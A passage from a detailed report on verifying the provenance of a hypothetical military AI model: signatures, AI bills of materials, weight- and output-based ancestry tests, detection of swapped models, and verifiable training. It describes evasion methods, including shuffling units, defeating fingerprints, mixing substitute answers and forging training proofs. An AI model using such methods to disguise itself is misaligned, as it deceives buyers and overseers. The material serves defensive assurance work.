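6. It compares the hash of its weights with the hash in state A's test report.

Shipwatch passes the first five checks but fails the sixth because state A tested e04 and state B has 91b, although nobody has tampered with either file. The integrator's quantisation statement explains the difference, and the two states can verify it themselves. Quantisation is a fixed calculation, so state A could repeat it on its 16-bit file with the same software and settings and see whether the result is 91b. This resembles the "reproducible builds" that the eight-nation guidance recommends. A match would prove that 91b came from e04,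 but not that the smaller file identifies ships equally well.

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat. State A would need all the photographs, the exact order in which the program used them, and very similar computers. Small rounding differences can build up over thousands of training steps, so even an honest repetition might produce a different hash.

State B becomes a supplier itself once it trains an adapter. While the adapter stays in a separate file, the integrator's signature remains valid for everything else. If state B merges the adapter into the weights, the integrator's signature no longer matches, and state B has to sign the new file and issue a statement identifying both inputs. Otherwise, the next ally to receive the aircraft will have weights that nobody has vouched for.

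Nor does a valid signature mean that a file is current. Last year's Shipwatch also came from the integrator, so a crew that loaded it by mistake would see its signature pass. State B therefore needs a list of approved hashes as well as a signature check, and it needs to check the files on the aircraft and not just at the depot. (Some chips can attest to which files they have loaded.)

### When nobody signed the base model

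Now suppose that the company in state A never signed its base model. The integrator downloaded the weights from a public site, fine-tuned them and signed the result. State B's signature check still succeeds, because it covers only the integrator's files. When state B traces the build statements back, it finds the integrator's statement that it started from 7c1, but no confirmation from the company that 7c1 is its model. If an attacker had replaced the weights on the download site, the integrator would have fine-tuned the attacker's model and signed the result in good faith.

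If the company kept the original, it can close this gap even years later by hashing its copy and signing the hash. If that hash is 7c1, the integrator started from the right file. If the company won't help, the integrator can at least sign a dated statement of where it got the file, and state B can compare hashes with other organisations that downloaded the same release. None of this works if the integrator kept neither the base model nor its hash.

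An integrator could also deliberately leave out the base model, much as Anysphere launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. The signature would still be valid. To detect the omission, State B would have to notice that the build statements started with a finished model of unexplained origin, or examine the weights.

### How long a signature lasts

A patrol aircraft can fly for decades, and the signatures on its software may have to last as long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any are used for signatures. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.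 If a signature algorithm is affected, an attacker might be able to sign sabotaged weights in the integrator's name. State B could then trust an old signature only if it could show that the signature predates the attack, for instance with a top hash it saved from the log at the time. The main replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard from the US standards agency NIST, and the two companies say their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NSA specifies the strongest version, ML-DSA-87, for US national security systems, and also allows two older methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Separate research has left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long run, though it found no practical break, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. LMS and XMSS rely only on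 hash functions, so a second signature made with one of them would be a sensible precaution for weights that must last for decades. State B should also make sure that the aircraft's computer can accept new algorithms, since NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

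### What governments ask for

CISA argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in software bills of materials because AI is software, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Buyers can now use two sets of international guidance to make more specific requests.

The eight-nation guidance, updated in March 2026, comes from agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to require bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software, or equivalent documents. It is quite strict about versions. A buyer should keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved, and should test each new version before using it. The guidance is vaguer about training data. Buyers should choose models whose documentation lists their training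 data sources, but there is no separate entry for fine-tuning data. The guidance also suggests putting audit rights in contracts. These could help state B more than another completed form, because an auditor could compare the integrator's statement with its purchase records and find the data broker.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) goes into much more detail. Its guidance of May 2026 sets out 50 elements for an AI bill of materials, covering the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. These are the elements that bear most directly on a model's version and fine-tuning:

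| G7 element | What the supplier should record | What state B could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The producer's own version identifier, or "unknown" | A change that did not get a new number |
| Model timestamp | When the model was last updated | What the update changed |
| Model hash value | The hash of the weights or other model files, or "unknown" | How the weights came about |
| Model producer | The companies behind the training, which can include fine-tuning | A subcontractor that nobody listed |
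| Model description | Capabilities, limitations and lineage, such as the model that was fine-tuned | An earlier ancestor that the supplier did not know about |
| Model training properties | The training techniques, including fine-tuning; a link to documentation is enough | A later edit to the linked page |
| Dataset description | What the data was for, such as fine-tuning, and possibly whether it is private | A dataset that the supplier left out |
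| Dataset provenance | The sources, creator, collection methods, processing and labelling | Where a data broker really got its pictures |
| Dataset hash | The hash of the dataset file | Poisoned pictures, unless state B can inspect the data |

If these elements were completed honestly and fully, state B would learn most of what it wants to know about Shipwatch's origin, but less about what happened afterwards. None of the 50 elements is specifically for adapters, quantised copies or the written instructions that accompany each request. A careful integrator could list an adapter as a component or describe the quantisation in the lineage, but it is possible to complete every element without mentioning either.

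Neither document binds a defence ministry. The G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory", and the eight-nation guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. Law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its rules for general-purpose models can still apply to the company that made the base model.

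A ministry can make the guidance binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract, as CISA recommends for ordinary bills of materials. But state B may not be able to do this if it receives Shipwatch from state A and has no contract with the integrator. It would then depend on state A having demanded both the records and the right to share them.

### How complete are the records?

It is much less clear how complete such records are in practice. The eight-nation and G7 documents describe what suppliers should record, but neither measures what suppliers do record. The G7 elements are also only months old, and in its announcement of them, the French cyber agency ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

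Signatures and parts lists so far appear to leave large gaps, especially in training history. When OpenSSF introduced its signing format in June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described training data sources, model version and hardware as details to add later. According to the eight-nation guidance, tools for tracking every change to a dataset are still in development. CISA lists AI software and validation among the areas that need further work. Outsiders did not learn the identity of Composer 2's base model from a bill of materials.

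State B should therefore be wary of judging a supplier by how many fields it completed. An integrator's sales office could fill in every field of the bill from memory and get it wrong, while the engineers who trained the model might honestly enter "unknown" in three of them.

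## Can tests reveal a model's ancestry, or that it has been swapped?

If the integrator's records are false or list the base model as "unknown", state B can still examine the model itself. Some statistical tests can show that two models share an origin even when their files have different hashes. Others can show that a server's answers do not match the model the customer is paying for. Researchers often call the patterns these tests measure "fingerprints", but unlike hashes, they identify a model only with some probability.

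### Comparing weights

A model's weights are random before training, and traces of those starting values survive training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether two models are related. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test is designed to refute, is that the models' starting weights were drawn separately. Even two models with the same design and training data count as independent if their starting weights were drawn this way.

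It is hard to know how similar two unrelated models would be by chance. Zhu and colleagues solve this by shuffling a model's hidden units, which are small calculations whose results each layer combines. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves all the weights attached to them, the model still gives the same answers. Standard training methods treat every unit alike, so training from a random start could just as easily have produced the shuffled version.

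Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. Unit 5 in Shipwatch should therefore resemble unit 5 in its base model, and shuffling one of the two models should make them look much less alike. If the models are unrelated, shuffling makes no systematic difference. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of the two models are.
2. Make 99 copies of one model, each with its units in a different random order.
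3. Measure how similar each copy is to the other model.
4. Rank the original score among all 100 scores.

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. That chance is the p-value of a first-place result, meaning the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With *T* copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*T* + 1), so 99 copies cannot give a p-value below 0.01, even for two identical models.

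This floor is a problem for a buyer with many suspected base models to check. If state B compared Shipwatch with 150 unrelated base models, it should expect one or two of them to reach 0.01 by chance. More copies would lower the floor, but each one needs another comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a test that needs no copies. A program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models every order is equally likely, so a standard formula gives the p-value.

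They tried the tests on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 7B. These formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related, and the tests identified all 69. With the shortcut, the p-values for related models were typically too small for the computer's number format to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly gave no sign that they were related.

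The p-values depend on assumptions about the training of only one of the two models. The company in state A could therefore test a suspect model against its own without trusting the supplier. A positive result would show that the two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third.

### Cisco's kit and its definition of descent

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool from 2026, lets buyers run this kind of comparison. It first compares the designs of two models. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights in five ways, including how each model represents tokens relative to one another and how closely a sample of the weight values matches. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In Cisco's evaluation, 0.70 was the dividing line between related and unrelated models.

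The kit classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The four errors involved models that had been drastically rebuilt, such as by cutting a 12-layer model to 4 narrower layers or replacing its whole vocabulary. The kit can also compare a single model with a database of about 150 base models, which would help state B if it did not already suspect a particular one.

To decide which pairs should count as related, Cisco wrote a set of definitions that it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models are related if at least one of five conditions holds:

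| Cisco's condition | Example with Shipwatch | Can a comparison of weights show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct descent | The integrator fine-tunes the company's base model | Usually |
| Indirect descent | The integrator trains a fresh model on the base model's answers | Generally not |
| Mechanical transformation | The integrator turns the 16-bit weights into 4-bit weights | Usually |
| Identity | State B receives an exact copy | Yes, but a hash is simpler |
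| Transitivity | State B's 4-bit file descends from the base model through the 16-bit file | Usually, but not the steps in between |

The constitution also lists nine ways one model can descend from another, including continued training, adapters, merging and changes to the vocabulary. It lists eight resemblances that do not count as descent, such as a shared design, a shared vocabulary, or membership in the same family when a company trained each size of model separately. State B should therefore run the weight comparison even if the kit's first stage finds identical designs.

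Cisco counts a distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate another model's answers, as a descendant of the model it imitates. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent because its training started from its own random weights. An ally that bans models descended from a particular developer's models has to choose between these definitions. Under Cisco's definition, the Chinese models trained on answers extracted from American models have American ancestors, although a comparison of weights might find no connection.

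Cisco labels two models independent when the evidence is unclear, reasoning that a false accusation has immediate consequences, while other checks may catch a missed relationship. That is sensible for licence disputes but risky for a military buyer, because an official could read "independent" as a finding when the evidence was inconclusive. State B should record such cases as "unknown".

### Comparing answers

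A customer who can only query a model over a network cannot compare its weights with another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs. The test gives two models the same random fragments of text and counts how often both produce the same next token. A fine-tuned model usually agrees with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

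Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the proposed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose Shipwatch agrees with the company's base model on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 46%. The standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 3,000), or 1.3 percentage points. The 4-point gap is about 3.1 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tries if the two true rates were equal. With only 300 prompts, the same gap would be about one standard error and would arise by chance about one time in six.

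Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. When they tested a single suspected parent instead of searching a whole list, nearly all the relationships they reported were real. State B would have this easier task if the integrator had named a base model and State B only wanted to check that claim.

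The choice of controls strongly affected the results. In a varied collection that included medical and coding models, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported using only four randomly chosen controls were real. Two medical models may agree because both learned medical language, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models. For Shipwatch, state B would want controls that were also trained on material about ships. The largest model in the experiments had 4 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

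### What hides a model's ancestry?

**Distillation.** A student model that starts from random weights inherits no units from its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests another way of comparing weights, also treats distilled students as unrelated to their teachers. Comparing outputs is more likely to reveal the link, because a student trained to imitate a teacher should agree with it unusually often. But this agreement alone would not show whether the supplier copied the teacher's weights or only its answers.

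**Merging and compression.** Merging an adapter into a model's weights does little to hide their origin. In *Training Leaves Traces*, versions of the small language model GPT-2 with merged adapters scored 0.998 on average, on a scale where 1 means clearly related. Copies with 8-bit or 6-bit weights scored 0.999. Deleting 30–70% of the weights had more effect, but the lowest score was 0.855. These averages come from only three to nine models each, and none of the copies stored its weights as coarsely as Shipwatch's 4-bit file.

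The output test can also miss the parents of a model made by combining two whole models. When the test searches a list of possible parents, it identifies one only if that candidate is a closer match than every other candidate and the controls. If an integrator blended two models equally, neither might be a closer match than the other, and the test would report no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes a method for finding a set of ancestors, and its experiments include 455 models with up to three generations of ancestors.

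**Heavy retraining.** The more a company trains a model, the less it may resemble its parent. Zhu and colleagues' tests still worked on Llemma after 750 billion extra tokens of training, but other methods are more fragile. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that several existing fingerprints largely tracked the similarity of the training data, so they could miss a descendant later trained on very different material. Shipwatch's photographs are unlike the general collection used to train its base model, so state B should prefer a method that has been shown to recognize descendants despite such a change in data.

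An integrator could disguise a model's ancestry from Zhu and colleagues' basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's answers. Their more robust test uses two tables of weights whose units must stay in the same order as each other. It pairs up the units of the two models once with each table and checks whether the pairings agree. This test still distinguished related models from unrelated ones when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results don't come with the basic test's exact mathematical guarantee, although they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models.

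Other fingerprints have done worse against an opponent. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A newer method, described in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), held up better against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. When the attacker trained one model harder to hide its origin, the similarity barely fell any further, but the model's performance suffered substantially. There is less evidence that output tests can withstand such attacks. Nikolić and colleagues leave the study of opponents who adapt to the test to later work, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer output test, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it.

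### Testing Shipwatch's ancestry

State B holds Shipwatch's 4-bit weights, so it should start with those. If the company publishes its base model, state B can convert the 4-bit weights back to ordinary numbers and run Zhu and colleagues' robust test and Cisco's kit. If the company keeps its weights secret, state B could ask it to run the comparison while officials from both states watch. As a last resort, state B could compare the two models' answers to a few thousand text prompts, with the integrator's instructions and the ship register switched off.

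A match would support the integrator's claim about the base model but reveal little about how that model was later adapted. Shipwatch would match its base whether or not the integrator had fine-tuned it a second time on the data broker's pictures.

If there is no match, state B should search Cisco's database for another base. If it finds a strong match with a Chinese open-weight model that the integrator never mentioned, state B should repeat the comparison with a different method and ask the integrator for its training records. A check like this could catch another case like Composer 2, provided the buyer had the weights. If the database contains no match either, the base may be a secret model, one that Cisco has not included, or one that has been disguised.

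### Has somebody swapped the model?

Now suppose state B's coastal headquarters does not hold Shipwatch's weights, but sends photographs to the integrator's server and receives descriptions of the ships. The integrator could save money by using a smaller model, or an engineer could load the wrong version by mistake. Headquarters has no file to hash, so it has to judge from the answers whether the right model is running.

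*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking for a swapped model as a standard statistical problem called a two-sample test. The customer collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the server, using the same prompts and settings, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Models often pick their words partly at random, so even two answers from the same model to the same prompt can differ.

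Their best version of the test compares answers token by token. Let *a* be the average share of positions at which two answers from the trusted copy agree, *b* the same for two answers from the server, and *c* the same for one answer from each. The test calculates *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If the sources are the same, all three should be about equal and the result close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 0.30 but *c* is only 0.22, the result is 0.16. To estimate how large a result chance could produce, a program can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate.

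In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected quantisation or hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time. It detected nearly every swap between different models, though for some pairs of Llama models it missed about a quarter of swaps. It detected fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

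In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints, the network addresses where companies offer a model. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the Llama weights Meta had published. This did not show that anyone had swapped the model at those 11 endpoints, because compression or different software could also explain the differences. The results are now out of date, since both the models and the services have changed.

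### Audits since 2024

Later researchers found ways for a dishonest provider to evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised copy with answers from the original. When the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model its name did not help either, because a hidden instruction could make it give a different one.

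Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible token. But many providers do not reveal these, and the same weights give slightly different probabilities on different hardware or software. They concluded that no software-only method could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat, and pointed to secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

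Swaps seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test based on their answers to specially chosen questions. Two endpoints sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The researchers caution that a match does not prove which model was running or what the seller intended.

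Their results also show why an accuracy test is a poor way to detect a swap. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The genuine versions of the two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on a mathematics competition. Similarly, a substitute for Shipwatch might match it on large steel ships but do much worse on small wooden craft.

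By 2026 researchers could often estimate what share of a server's answers came from a substitute model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS that repeatedly asks a server for random numbers or strings. Models' answers to such requests aren't truly random, and their patterns differ from model to model. Suppose 2% of the real model's strings and 62% of the substitute's are unusual for the real model. If 20% of the server's strings are unusual, the substitute's share is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. For pairs of models different enough to test, IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

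IRIS also raised an alarm for 14 of 15 pairs of companies that were serving the same model. It had correctly detected differences in quantisation and low-level software, but no company had substituted another model.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these harmless differences from swaps. Their test calculates how improbable each answer is under the real model's weights. A harmless change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The test adjusts for the common shift, then counts the remaining outliers. The customer needs a copy of the weights, but only one answer per prompt.

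The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When a substitute model supplied 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Once adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences, two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected none of these swaps in the settings where the researchers compared the tests.

The test still rarely detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Even when this substitute supplied a quarter of 400 answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Loading last year's Shipwatch by mistake would be a similar case. The test also raised an alarm in at least 79% of audits of a provider that was running the right model but had added its own hidden instructions.

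### Why an alarm is stronger evidence than a pass

A tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance by studying honest models, but the miss rate depends on how a dishonest provider cheats. The provider can choose a very similar substitute, use it rarely, or send suspected test questions to the real model. A very short test may get no answers from the substitute. If the substitute supplies 10% of the answers, ten requests have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all going to the real model.

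When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on servers whose models they knew, it raised an alarm in 81.3% of the checks on swapped models and 4.7% of those on unswapped ones. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds of a swap by about 17 (81.3/4.7), while a pass divided them by only about 5 (95.3/18.7). For the hard case in *API-TAIL*, a pass would leave the odds almost unchanged.

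An alarm still would not prove that the model had been swapped. If state B initially put the odds of a swap at 1 to 10, an alarm from this test would raise the probability to a little over 60%. State B would need to repeat the audit with new prompts, and would still have to find out whether a different model or a different setting caused the alarm.

Ancestry tests are also better at showing that models are related than that they are unrelated. A comparison of weights is extremely unlikely to give a tiny p-value if the models are unrelated. A large p-value could mean that they are unrelated, that somebody distilled or disguised the model, or that state B compared it with the wrong base model. Positive results from output tests are weaker evidence of shared ancestry, because similar training data can make unrelated models produce similar outputs.

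### Testing Shipwatch over a network

To audit the integrator's server, state B's headquarters needs reference answers from a copy it trusts. State A's ministry has the 16-bit weights it tested, so it could run 25 photographs through them ten times each. Headquarters would then send the same photographs to the server, also ten times each. Each request should ask for a short description of the ship, since a one-word answer such as "trawler" leaves very little to compare. Gao and colleagues tested only text prompts, so the two states should first try the method on versions of Shipwatch they know are different.

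State A should match the server's instructions and settings as closely as it can, and both sides should switch off the ship register, because a clerk's edit to it could otherwise cause a false alarm. Headquarters should choose ordinary photographs that the integrator has never seen and mix them with its daily work. It should also spread the requests over several days, in case the server uses a different model when busy.

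If the audit raises an alarm, headquarters should ask the integrator for the exact configuration before accusing it. The server may be running the same 4-bit weights as the aircraft rather than the weights state A tested. State A could check this by producing a second set of reference answers with the 4-bit weights. If the server's answers match, the integrator has probably not substituted another model, but headquarters is still relying on a version that state A never tested.

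## Can a supplier prove how a model was trained without handing it over?

Neither a match with the declared base model nor the integrator's signed build statement can rule out a second round of fine-tuning on the data broker's pictures. State B therefore needs evidence of the training itself. The obvious evidence is the photographs, the weights and the training program, but the integrator and state A's navy want to keep these secret.

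Researchers have developed four methods. A verifier can repeat parts of the training, an auditor can repeat all of it, the trainer can supply a mathematical proof, or a secure chip can sign a record of what it ran. Repeating the training requires showing the trainer's secrets to an outsider, while proofs and secure chips can keep them hidden.

### Repeating parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to check a training run without repeating the whole of it:

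1. During training, the integrator regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights. It also records the settings and which photographs the program used between checkpoints, in order.
2. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints. The original method picks those in which the weights moved furthest.
3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the training steps, and measures how far its weights end up from the integrator's.
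4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the verifier rejects the record.

Even if the supplier is honest, repeating the training on a different chip gives slightly different results because chips round numbers differently. The threshold therefore has to be larger than these differences but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

Random checks work well against large-scale fraud. If a share *s* of the segments is invented and the verifier checks *k* of them, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives a probability of about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* of finding at least one invented segment. Thirty checks succeed 96% of the time if 10% of segments are invented, but only 26% of the time if 1% are, and a short extra round of fine-tuning could easily be that small a share. The integrator must also commit to its record, for instance by publishing a hash of the record,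 before it learns which segments the verifier will check. The paper's measurements roughly matched the formula, but its models had at most 500,000 weights.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) and other work showed that a cheat could forge a proof under the original method by exploiting its tolerance for rounding differences. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several attacks. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or design training examples that push the weights towards it. A forger can also join the records of two different runs and hide the jump between them with invented checkpoints that blend the two.

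Choi and colleagues counter the first two attacks by calculating the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the entire data set. Changing even one photograph produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order, so a forger cannot choose either to fit a false account of the training.

To detect invented checkpoints, Choi and colleagues rely on the fact that models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen. The verifier takes the model's average error on examples left out of training and subtracts its error on one training example. The result should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on that example. If it doesn't, the checkpoint is suspect. They tested this on language models with up to 1 billion weights. Checking 1% of the examples this way, together with the check on their order, would take about 1.3% as much computing as the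 original training. Repeating suspicious segments would take more.

These tests are still weak against the poisoning described earlier, in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model. Choi and colleagues say their method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few segments of training, and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The verifier also needs to see the data, weights and code.

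In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the adjustments that training calculates from the model's errors, instead of the weights. They first measure how much honestly computed gradients vary between chips, then reject any larger difference. They also designed an attack that changes selected answers while barely affecting the model's overall score. It got past the 2021 and 2023 methods in at least one setting each, but never past OVIG. Random audits added 14.3% to the computation used to fine-tune Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. OVIG relies on a committee with an honest majority and doesn't keep the training data private in a dispute.

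### Repeating all of the training

An auditor who repeats the entire fine-tuning would ideally get a file with the same hash, but rounding differences normally prevent this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences, in which the trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each stage.

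Rounding alone isn't enough, because it can turn a tiny difference between chips into a large one. If the trainer's chip gets 0.3499 and the auditor's gets 0.3501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0.4. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor copies the decision. Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA chip this way.

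If the two sides' hashes differ, they can find where the training diverged by first comparing hashes of the checkpoint halfway through. If these match, the divergence is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. They then split that half in the same way and continue until one segment is left, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can rerun that segment to decide who is right, which also protects an honest integrator from a false accusation.

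The largest model in these experiments was GPT-2, with 117 million weights. With this method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. State B can use several auditors and needs only one of them to be honest, but each must receive the weights and the data. A dishonest trainer could make rounding decisions in its own favor, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let it choose only among models that the declared data and settings could have produced.

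Repeating Shipwatch's full training run would expose the data broker's photographs to the auditor. The auditor would train on only the declared photographs, so its weights should differ from the integrator's if the integrator had used even one undeclared photograph, which spot checks could easily miss. But if somebody had poisoned a declared photograph, the auditor would train on it too and reproduce the poisoned model.

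Repeating the training to check it is practical for fine-tuning but hardly practical for a base model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating every training run would take as much computing as all the original runs combined.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data it concerns. The integrator would prove that it has weights and photographs matching published fingerprints, and that training the starting weights on those photographs with the agreed procedure produces the finished weights.

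The integrator's program first commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results. A commitment works like a hash, but it also lets the program later prove facts about individual values. The program then rewrites the training as equations, and the verifier tests them at random points instead of recalculating everything.

A few random tests are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If a cheating supplier claims the wrong line and the verifier tests one of 2²⁵⁴ points at random, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁴.

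Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers. In a model whose tables have 4,096 columns, each number in the result is typically a sum of 4,096 terms. A procedure called sumcheck tests the claimed sum in 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left to check and 4,096 is 2¹². In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial and the verifier answers with a random number. The verifier then only has to check a few values against the commitments. For calculations that are not simple sums and products, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

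The proofs take much longer to produce than to check. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For a step with one training example, proving took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre chip, the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than four seconds. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step.

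*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds, but does not give the model's size. The method combines the proofs for all the steps into one certificate, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check and is tied to a list of the data's sources and licences. It uses simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. A supplier would have to deliver the model trained this way, so a ministry should test that version.

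The 13-billion figure applies only to adapters. When training changes all the weights, proofs have reached only tens of millions of weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one such system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds per step for a model with 10 million weights.

A verifier must trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not an auditor or a chip manufacturer. Liao and colleagues' proofs rely on a mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, that a large quantum computer could solve. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based alternatives as plausibly safe from such computers, which would suit an aircraft that will be in service for decades. Secrecy also has limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier systems of this kind did not hide a model's design, which companies often treat as highly sensitive.

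### Proving a score or an answer instead

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove a test score instead of the training history, because proving the history would take more computation. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot tune the model to them. It then proves how well the committed model did. For a 13-billion-weight model, the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured would take about 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. State B could use this method to confirm a score for a model it is not allowed to hold, but it would learn almost nothing about how the integrator trained the model.

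Other systems prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. If state B's headquarters could demand such proofs from the integrator's server, it would not need statistical tests to detect a swapped model. The main obstacle has been slowness. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took over 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed a 2,048-token prompt. They also list a newer system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on a single chip.

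### Why an adapter is easier to prove than a base model

Suppose state B passes one of its patrol aircraft to a third ally, state C. State C wants proof that state B trained the adapter only on a declared set of 10,000 infrared recordings, but state B won't hand over the recordings because they would reveal how well its cameras can see.

State B's adapter leaves each large table W fixed and trains only two small tables, U and V. Let *x* be the list of 4,096 numbers that enters a table, and *g* the list showing how the model's error would change with each number that comes out. To train W, the program would have to calculate *gx*ᵀ, a table of 16.8 million adjustments. For the adapter, it calculates *g*(V*x*)ᵀ for U and (Uᵀ*g*)*x*ᵀ for V, which together contain only 131,072 adjustments. Because W never changes, the prover also needs to commit to it only once.

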